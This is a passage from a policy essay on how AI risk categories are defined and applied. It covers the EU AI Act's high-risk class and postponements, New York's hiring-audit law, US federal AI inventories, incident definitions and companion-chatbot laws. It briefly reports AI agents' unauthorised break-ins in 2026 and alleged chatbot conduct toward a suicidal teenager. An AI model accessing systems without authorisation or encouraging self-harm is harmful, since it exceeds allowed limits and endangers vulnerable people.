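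When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. Dantas opposes this argument but states it more fully. On this argument, a general model can attempt almost any task, so if the ability to do a high-risk task were enough, nearly every general-purpose product would be high-risk and the separate category for general-purpose AI would collapse.

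The Act's wording gives the companies some support. It defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider" and distinguishes this from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. But paragraph 12 can treat a foreseeable use as intended because the provider failed to exclude it. The rule that makes a customer the provider would also be pointless if every general-purpose system were already high-risk. In practice, no company could properly test an all-purpose assistant's accuracy for every use on the list.

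Dantas replies that the objection misreads the Commission's rule. Under paragraph 12, a system that can be put to high-risk uses counts as high-risk only if the company also presents it as good for anything and fails to exclude those uses. Dantas thinks companies can exclude them, since they already train their models to refuse help with bombs and biological weapons. A company could meet the duties for the high-risk uses only, meet them for the whole system, or sell a version that blocks those uses. Dantas objects to selling an unrestricted system without meeting the duties, and says companies that think a use is wrongly listed, such as marking students' work, should argue for changing the list.

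This reply is right about the wording of paragraph 12, but the comparison with weapons is weaker. A request for a bomb recipe is fairly easy to recognise, but a manager can paste in 30 CVs and ask only for a summary of each person's strengths. A model trained to refuse that might also refuse a job seeker who wants help with a CV. Paragraph 12 also requires less than Dantas does, because consistent documents appear to be enough to satisfy it.

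If most companies respond by just revising their documents, their assistants will leave the high-risk class and the duties will pass to thousands of customers, many of whom will not realise it. Officials would then learn little more than they do today. But paragraph 12 would at least stop companies from advertising an assistant for recruitment while disclaiming that use in the small print.

It is also unclear who would apply the paragraph. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office would normally supervise it. However, an assistant deemed intended for every high-risk use would also be intended for use in courts and power grids, which the amendments leave to national authorities. The amending regulation has no evident rule for that overlap.

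The Commission extended its consultation by a month and appears not to have published the final guidelines by early December 2026. Jones Day expects them before the high-risk rules apply, now set for December 2027. Even once they are final, a company that disagreed with paragraph 12 could ignore it and defend its own reading of "intended purpose" in court, at the risk of a fine.

### How late standards postponed the category

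The Digital Omnibus changed both which AI systems count as high-risk and when the rules for them take effect. The European Parliament attributes the delay to late standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply.

A company can comply without a standard, but it is harder. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, so without a standard each company has to decide what is appropriate and hope that the authority agrees. Some manufacturers also risked losing the option to certify their own goods. Certain product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, but for goods with high-risk AI, standards or similar official specifications must also cover all the Act's requirements.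 Otherwise the manufacturer needs an outside assessor, and governments were also late in setting up the system for appointing assessors.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until it had confirmed that standards and other aids were ready, with a latest start date for each route into the high-risk class. This would have made the date a legal category took effect depend partly on the speed of technical committees. The Parliament and the Council removed this condition and made the latest dates the actual ones, 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These are sixteen and twelve months later than the original dates. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would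 have applied.

Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The new dates apply whether or not the others are ready, so companies could face the same difficulty in late 2027, and legislators could face the same pressure to postpone.

Some systems will escape the rules for much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk rules generally cover a system already on sale only if its design changes significantly after the start date. According to the preamble to the amendments, one unit sold before that date exempts all later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years with no high-risk file and no duty to report incidents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software changes often, so many tools will lose this exemption, but the provider will be the first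 to judge whether retraining a model is a significant design change.

### Machinery and the unions

Annex I of the Act has two sections listing the product laws that can make AI high-risk. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts and toys, has to meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most of the requirements to each sector's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission now has to write AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

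The trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the ETUC, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a warehouse forklift with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani say that parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the change, although the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and they fear the result will be a weaker copy of the original safeguards. Manufacturers can follow the Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

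Ståhl and Romani's complaint about a two-year gap is weaker than it looks. The high-risk rules for lifts and toys do not apply until August 2028 either, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late. The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules, due to apply from January 2027, for safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These include keeping data on the system's safety decisions for a year, so the forklift might leave more of a record than they suggest. Delay is still a real danger, because the rules for lifts will start on the fixed date even if the standards are missing, whereas machinery gets the transferred requirements only when the Commission writes them.

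The list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over is a better reason for concern. It covers risk management, testing, logging, monitoring and incident reports, but leaves out the duties of deployers, including employers' duty to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Other EU law still requires employers to inform workers about the equipment they use, but it has no specific rule about AI.

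The unions also worry about the term "safety component". The amendments exclude AI that serves only convenience, performance, service efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a forklift slows down in corners to save its battery. The manufacturer could call this performance optimisation and not count it as a safety component. But if drivers come to rely on it, a fault that sends a loaded truck into a corner at full speed endangers people. The preamble supports the manufacturer's reading because it emphasises the provider's chosen purpose, while the binding articles support a more cautious reading by an authority. Ståhl and Romani warn that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. Emergency braking qualifies under the present wording, both because it is meant to prevent injury and because its failure could cause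 injury.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has mainly bought itself time. This is a fair description of the changes to Annex III, since the amendments left its eight areas and their listed uses as they were. It does not fit the product route, where a whole sector moved to another law. Further cuts may follow, since by August 2027 the Commission has to specify which high-risk duties it will limit for products whose own laws already protect people at least as well.

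The Omnibus also adds an annex of codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessor is qualified to examine. "Agentic AI" shares the last code with any other emerging technology the list does not cover, which makes that code a residual category of the kind Bowker and Star describe. The code changes no company's duties, but records kept using this list could not distinguish agents from those other technologies.

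### Products arranged to avoid a dispute

A company can avoid a dispute over classification by designing or describing its product so that nobody questions its category. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. A company might try to escape the Act's scope altogether, claim an exemption such as the one for research, or have its product placed in a category with lighter duties. This could save it considerable money, as Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs.

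The main example of the third strategy comes from education. A company launches a product for schools as a general-purpose model, with teaching as one of its many uses. The company can then reach the same pupils with fewer duties than it would have for a high-risk system.

The example needs some correction. Many uses in education, such as feedback on practice exercises, are not high-risk, so the disguise is worthwhile only for listed uses such as marking or admissions. Dantas also points out that the rules for models apply alongside the rules for systems. A finished product that marks essays is an AI system whatever its maker calls the model inside. The company would therefore have to blur the product's purpose, which paragraph 12 is meant to prevent.

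Suppose a firm sells an essay marker to 40 universities. If it advertises the product as an essay marker, the firm is the only provider and has to keep a file and report serious incidents. If it relaunches the product as a writing assistant for schools, publishers and offices, with a scoring feature, paragraph 12 keeps it in the high-risk class. But if the firm's manual, contract and advertisements forbid using the scores for marks that count towards a degree, each university that uses them that way anyway becomes a provider. There could then be 40 providers instead of one, and officials might hear from none of them.

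Yew and colleagues also anticipated this second move, expecting companies to be deliberately unimaginative about how customers might use a product because a narrow stated purpose passes the duties on. Paragraph 12 makes vague descriptions riskier and narrow ones more attractive.

Some of their other predictions now look less likely. They suggested that a firm could place a person between the model and the result, then argue that the system lacked autonomy. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, adopted a month after the paper appeared, make that argument hard to make. Other tactics are still plausible. A developer could publish only the benchmarks on which its model looks weak, to avoid designation as a systemic risk. A company could adapt a high-risk system with written prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system.

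Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little of this has been observed. The Act was new when they wrote, so they relied largely on precedents from other fields. In one, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that fell outside the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. Breeders had been doing this for decades before those rules existed, so it is better evidence that a definition based on technique leaves out similar products than that companies changed their methods to escape the rules. In the education example, they note that developers already offer schools AI described as general-purpose, and suggest that avoision may have begun. But a developer that sells a general assistant to everyone will naturally sell it to schools too.

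The prediction that companies will respond to the high-risk rules with avoision is therefore well reasoned but has almost no direct evidence. The postponement will delay that evidence, because the high-risk duties do not fully apply until December 2027. Motives will also be hard to establish, since a company that narrows its product's stated purpose out of caution produces the same documents as one that wants to avoid the duties. Researchers could save the manuals and web pages of hiring and marking tools now and compare them with the versions on sale in 2028. If many tools kept their ranking and scoring features but stopped mentioning them, relabelling would be the most likely explanation.

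## What registers, audits and incident reports record

Europe's high-risk rules will produce no filings before December 2027, but two American schemes already show what gets reported when organisations decide for themselves whether a category applies to them. New York City has required audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year and label those that could seriously affect people. The government changed that label in 2025.

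### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for different sexes, races and ethnic groups each year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation.

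The department's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score 50 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and a skills test 20 percent needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, it no longer needs one, although the software still scores applicants in the same way.

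For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An audit could be missing for at least seven reasons. For example, the employer might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, might think its tool falls outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. An outsider can't tell which reason applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

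If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 90 percent of them had complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 percent. Nobody knows how many did, because the law requires nothing from an employer that thinks it is outside the definition.

A longer search found more audits but could not establish how many were missing. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, in a search that ran until November 2024. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent used software to track applicants. Comparing these figures overstates how many audits are missing, since some of this software only stores applications and some of these companies may not hire in New York. But if even a tenth of these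 companies used a covered tool, about four out of five of their audits would be missing.

### What an audit measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply.

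Applicants often don't state their sex or race, which makes the ratio much less certain than it looks. Suppose another 60 people applied in this example without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 160 women, and the ratio falls to 0.5. If it advanced all 60, the ratio rises to 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues report that 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Under the worst-case assumption, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing information were divided among the groups in the same way as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

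An audit may also contain little about the employer that posts it. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, or use test data if there are too few real records. In some cases, auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

Local Law 144 requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so nearly all of them cover nothing else. Wright and colleagues note that the first algorithmic hiring bias case settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in 2023, concerned software that screened out older applicants. The audit required by the law would not have measured age bias.

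### One problem found, or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The DCWP had found one problem in the bias audits that 32 companies had posted, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

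That difference came from the department's poor checking, not from the definition. These companies had already published audits, so officials did not have to argue about whether the law applied to them. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

Complaints were no more informative. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. The DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skipped an audit, but candidates have to know that a tool was used. The employer is responsible for notifying them, and an employer that considers itself outside the law does not send a notice.

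Employers also have reasons to stay silent. Fines can in theory reach $547,500 a year, which Wright and colleagues compare with discrimination cases that can cost much more. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence. This probably helps explain why 96 percent of the ratios in the 13 distinct reports they studied were above 0.8.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. These steps should improve reviews of existing audits, but they do not change the definition, so the employer with weights of 40, 40 and 20 still does not need an audit.

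### A new label for federal systems

American federal agencies have kept inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for agencies, required them to flag uses that were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced those rules that April, merged the two labels into one, "high-impact". An agency must test a high-impact use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people an appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the AI or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

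The inventories cover some software that might escape the EU's definition. OMB excludes programs that follow only human-written rules, but says that no system is too simple to count as AI. That should bring in regression models, whose status under the EU's definition lawyers dispute. The inventories omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify common commercial products in bulk, unless a particular use is high-impact.

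A simple comparison of the totals gives different answers depending on which 2024 figure one uses.

| Inventory | Uses listed | Uses flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first count (37 agencies) | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, later count (41 agencies) | about 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025 (41 agencies) | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) gives the first count. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the later total, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the later number of flagged uses. The number of flagged uses almost doubled from the first count, while their share hardly changed. If the later and fuller count is the baseline, the number rose by about a quarter and the share fell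 by a quarter.

NASA accounts for about a third of that fall. It listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and only one of the 425 was high-impact. A spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributed the jump to reporting changes that brought in research projects, not to a change in how NASA used AI. The other agencies together flagged 13.9 percent of their 2025 uses as high-impact.

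The wording of the category changed too. The 2024 memorandum used "principal basis" in its definition, but used the broader phrase "control or significantly influence" in its list of uses that agencies should presume to be covered. The 2025 memorandum uses "principal basis" in both places, so an agency whose tool sorts tips for investigators can now answer the presumption by saying that the tool's score is one input among several. Brookings describes the change as a shift from the broader phrase to the narrower one, while *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that the narrower phrase was already in the 2024 definition.

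### Systems whose label changed

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, so changes in the total number of uses do not distort the comparison. Agencies had flagged 207 of these uses in 2024. In 2025 they classified 175 of the 207 as high-impact, but not the other 32. They also gave the label to eight uses they had not flagged in 2024. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices.

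In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. If those reasons were sincere, the wording removed at least 17 of the 207 systems from the category, or about 8 percent. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the effect of changing a category, but it is only an estimate, because the administration changed along with the memorandum and many systems had no identifier to match them by.

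The 2025 inventory also contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four uses labelled high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process.

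More labels changed around 3 April 2026, the deadline for agencies to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Energy Department had relabelled two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, which also exempted them from the requirements.

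Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes, since it is odd to call an office assistant that drafts emails high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs also filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. In the cases FedScoop describes, far more systems stayed in the category than left it. But several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

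Agencies also apply the same definition very differently. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tabulation of OMB's file, the Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact (59 percent), while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its 447 (less than half a percent). The rates should differ, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and much of Health and Human Services' work is research, funding and regulation. But the health department also listed 89 health and medical uses, so the gap is hard to attribute to the work alone.

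### Late entries and blank fields

Even a correct label helps outsiders only if the entry is complete and appears in time. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) describes three facial recognition entries with 2025 deployment dates, although earlier reports indicated that the FBI had used the technology for years. FedScoop later reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed it. The department's revised inventory also dropped, without explanation, an entry for an assistant that helped airport security staff sort customers' questions.

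Journalists sometimes reported on AI systems before official inventories listed them. The news site 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers identify people from a photograph, before the Department of Homeland Security added it to its inventory. FedScoop noted that, in the same inventory, the department often used the option to declare presumed high-impact uses not high-impact.

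Blank fields are the biggest problem. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on managing risk. AI Analytics found no answer on testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, and an established appeal process for only 16. An agency that left a field blank may still have done the work, and agencies prepared most of these entries before the April deadline. But a reader of the inventory may not be able to tell whether anyone tested a tool that affects people's rights.

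### The EU database

The AI Act's public database will mainly list products, because the duty to register falls on providers, whereas federal agencies list uses and New York's employers publish audits of the tools they use. A CV-ranking program used by 4,000 companies will need one entry, and none of those companies will have to register. Public authorities, however, will have to register their own use of Annex III systems. Systems for police, migration and border control will go into a non-public section, and systems for critical infrastructure will go into national registers.

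Providers that exempt their own systems under Article 6(3) also have to register them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission considered it an excessive burden for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have written down their reasons for the exemption, but an authority could have asked for them only if it already knew about the system.

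The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement for providers to register in their deal of 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). The final regulation changed the details. The European Parliament's summary presents the changes as a way to streamline compliance and reduce costs.

Employers that decide New York's law does not cover them leave no record, so researchers can't calculate a compliance rate. If the EU database lists 300 hiring tools as high-risk and 900 as exempt, an authority will know that providers claim the exemption three times as often as they accept the high-risk class, and it can pick 50 of the exempt tools to inspect. The database will not include tools that their providers think fall outside Annex III, or software outside the definition of AI.

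The register of high-risk AI systems can't yet be used to judge anything, because registration starts only when the high-risk rules take effect. The exemption for products already on sale will also keep many older tools out, so for some years the newest tools will be the easiest to find.

### Three cases and the definition of a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

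- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

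The Dutch childcare benefits model would have met the definition, because the tax administration's use of nationality data broke data protection law. The model would also have been high-risk, and the tax administration would have been the obvious body to report it, since it ran the model for its own decisions. To do so, it would have had to conclude that its own model was unlawful, yet it used the model for years before the data protection authority began to investigate. A 15-day deadline that starts only when an organisation notices its own breach would have been little use in this case.

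In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If the same thing happened in the EU now, it would fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. General chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but OpenAI would still have a duty to report to the AI Office because it develops a model with systemic risk. Whether it filed a report would depend first on its own view of what caused the death. A small company running a companion app on a model below the compute threshold for systemic risk would have no such duty.

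The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 killed nobody, and unauthorised access to a computer system is not itself one of the four results, although it might involve a breach of data protection duties. The Code of Practice, however, asks the companies that signed it to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to their models, generally within five days. The disputed exemption for research could still remove the duty.

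None of the three cases involves a small harm to each of many people. The job-search program that steers women towards slightly worse-paid vacancies may well breach equality law, but nothing went wrong on a particular date, and nobody involved would think of it as an incident.

### What a media monitor collects

The OECD collects AI incidents regardless of the system's legal class. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers news reports automatically and sorts them into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The OECD's definition of an incident covers nearly the same kinds of harm as the EU's, and adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. It does not require the harm to be serious, the system to be high-risk, or a company to acknowledge the incident.

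This should make it better at catching new kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, synthetic media, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some rose and fell, and others declined. Several of the themes, such as faked videos and children's use of chatbots, mostly involve products that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk.

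The monitor measures news coverage as well as harm, and the OECD now calls it a "media discourse monitor". The OECD says that incidents are getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if newspapers ran 1,000 stories about AI in one month, 50 of them about incidents, and 3,000 a year later, 90 of them about incidents, the share would fall from 5 to 3 percent while the number of incident stories nearly doubled. A theme can also decline because editors lose interest in it.

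Some harms are easier to report as news than others. A faked video of a politician gives reporters a victim, a picture and a date, while a credit model that turns down slightly too many people in one district provides none of these until research or a lawsuit uncovers them. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a separate collection that also relies on published reports, deepfake scams are prominent in its trends because they are prominent in reporting. It adds that reporting in languages other than English matters because scams often exploit what is familiar to people in a particular place.

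A media monitor and a legal register are likely to miss different incidents. Neither is complete enough to check the other against, but researchers could use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both miss. If a country's authority received 100 incident reports in a year, newspapers covered 80 incidents involving the same class of systems, and only eight incidents were on both lists, most incidents would probably be on neither.

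### Categories, staff or incentives

A rough comparison of the American evidence suggests that, for systems inside the inventory, poor reporting hid more than relabelling did. The new category removed the label from about 15 percent of the systems that federal agencies had already flagged, while more than 85 percent of deployed systems with the label lacked some required information. New York's 32 audits also support this, since the department overlooked problems in documents that were already public.

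Categories could still be a major cause overall, because both comparisons include only systems that somebody had already declared. They leave out tools with no published audit or inventory entry, where the definition should have its largest effect. The definition, ignorance of the law and fear of lawsuits could each explain why an employer published no audit.

A narrow definition can make a small enforcement staff less effective. To prove that an employer broke New York's rule, an official has to find out how much weight its recruiters gave to a score, which requires interviews and internal documents. Officials would need much less evidence for each case under a law that covered every tool that scores applicants. What looks like weak enforcement is therefore partly a result of how legislators defined the category. But a department that misdirects most phone calls about a law would probably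 enforce a broader one badly too.

To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to inspect organisations regardless of how they classify themselves. New York could draw 300 employers at random, require each to say which software scores its applicants and how much weight the score carries, and have a panel decide which employers the law covers. It would probably need new legal powers, since Wright and colleagues say the present law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative.

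Suppose 280 of the 300 had published no audit. If 180 of those used covered tools, the main problem would be enforcement or incentives. If 180 used tools that scored applicants but fell just short of the definition, the main problem would be the definition itself. The city could then audit the covered tools and those that fell just short in the same way. If the uncovered tools produced similar disparities between groups, the definition would be leaving out the kind of harm the law was meant to reveal. If they produced much smaller disparities, the definition would be drawn in roughly the right place.

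To test whether weak enforcement or employers' incentives better explain the missing audits, the city could write to a random half of the covered employers to say that an inspector would visit within three months. If many more of them then published audits, that would suggest they had stayed silent because they did not expect anyone to check. If few did, fear of lawsuits would be a more likely explanation, and legal protection for employers that publish honest results might work better than more inspectors.

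From December 2027, EU authorities could run a similar test by comparing registered high-risk tools with tools that providers have registered as exempt and with unregistered tools. They would have to search the market to find the unregistered ones.

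## New categories made after a harm

Legislators sometimes create a new category for a product that fit no existing one, usually after the product has hurt somebody. New York and California did this for companion chatbots in 2025, and the EU did it in 2026 for apps that undress people in photographs. Companies had been offering both kinds of product for years.

### Companion chatbots without a class

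A companion chatbot talks with its user as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI openly sell this. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can play the same role, because many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language and remember earlier chats. It cites a report in which about half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 11 percent of them daily.

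The EU AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses does not include companionship, so AI companions normally only have to disclose that they are machines. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting a person's age could also apply. But according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority must show that the system's objective or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

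American medical-device law depends on the maker's stated purpose, much as the AI Act does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with a disease, which the FDA calls general wellness. An app for relieving everyday stress could therefore stay outside the rules, while the same app sold as a treatment for depression would normally be a medical device. When the FDA's advisers discussed AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI, although people were discussing their depression with products outside the regulated category.

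### From the first lawsuits to Adam's Law

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. California senators introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in January 2025, three months before the death of Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI. New York moved faster, enacting its rules in a budget bill in May 2025.

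Raine's death helped to get the Californian version of the category passed, though it did not create the category. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that SB 243 gained public attention after his death and after news of internal Meta documents that reportedly described "romantic" chats between its chatbot and children. The legislature passed the bill on 11 September 2025.

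On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it did not need a legal category for companion chatbots. But it has to choose the right companies, and it learns nothing from the developers of small apps it overlooks.

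In October 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064*. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom worried that it could unintentionally ban children from using such products altogether.

Before California's new category had any legal force, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI promised parental controls after the Raine lawsuit. Part of the improvement in these products therefore came from lawsuits and publicity.

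SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and within weeks the California Senate Judiciary Committee was analysing a bill to amend it. On 10 September Newsom signed a much longer law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The new law also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors.

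### Which chatbots count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot mainly as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". It must do this by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

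| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| An app that plays a romantic partner | Covered | Covered if it does all three things |
| A general assistant that remembers chats | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| A shop's customer-service bot | Excluded | Excluded |
| A game character that can discuss only the game | Excluded | No express exclusion, but unlikely to do all three things |
| A smart speaker that only follows commands | Excluded | Unlikely to do all three things |

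Whether these categories cover general assistants matters most, because Raine was using ChatGPT. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so a company could argue that its assistant is a work tool even if users confide in it. California's exclusion is harder to claim because it covers only bots used solely for such purposes.

A later New York bill, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), would largely close this gap for minors. It would cover nearly any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A customer-service or research bot would be exempt only if it could not respond on other topics. An inspector could check that by asking the bot about something else, without reading any advertisements.

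### What operators must report

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must include the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service and a description of the operator's procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis of an earlier version, that version required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. It also required independent audits. The final law includes none of these requirements.

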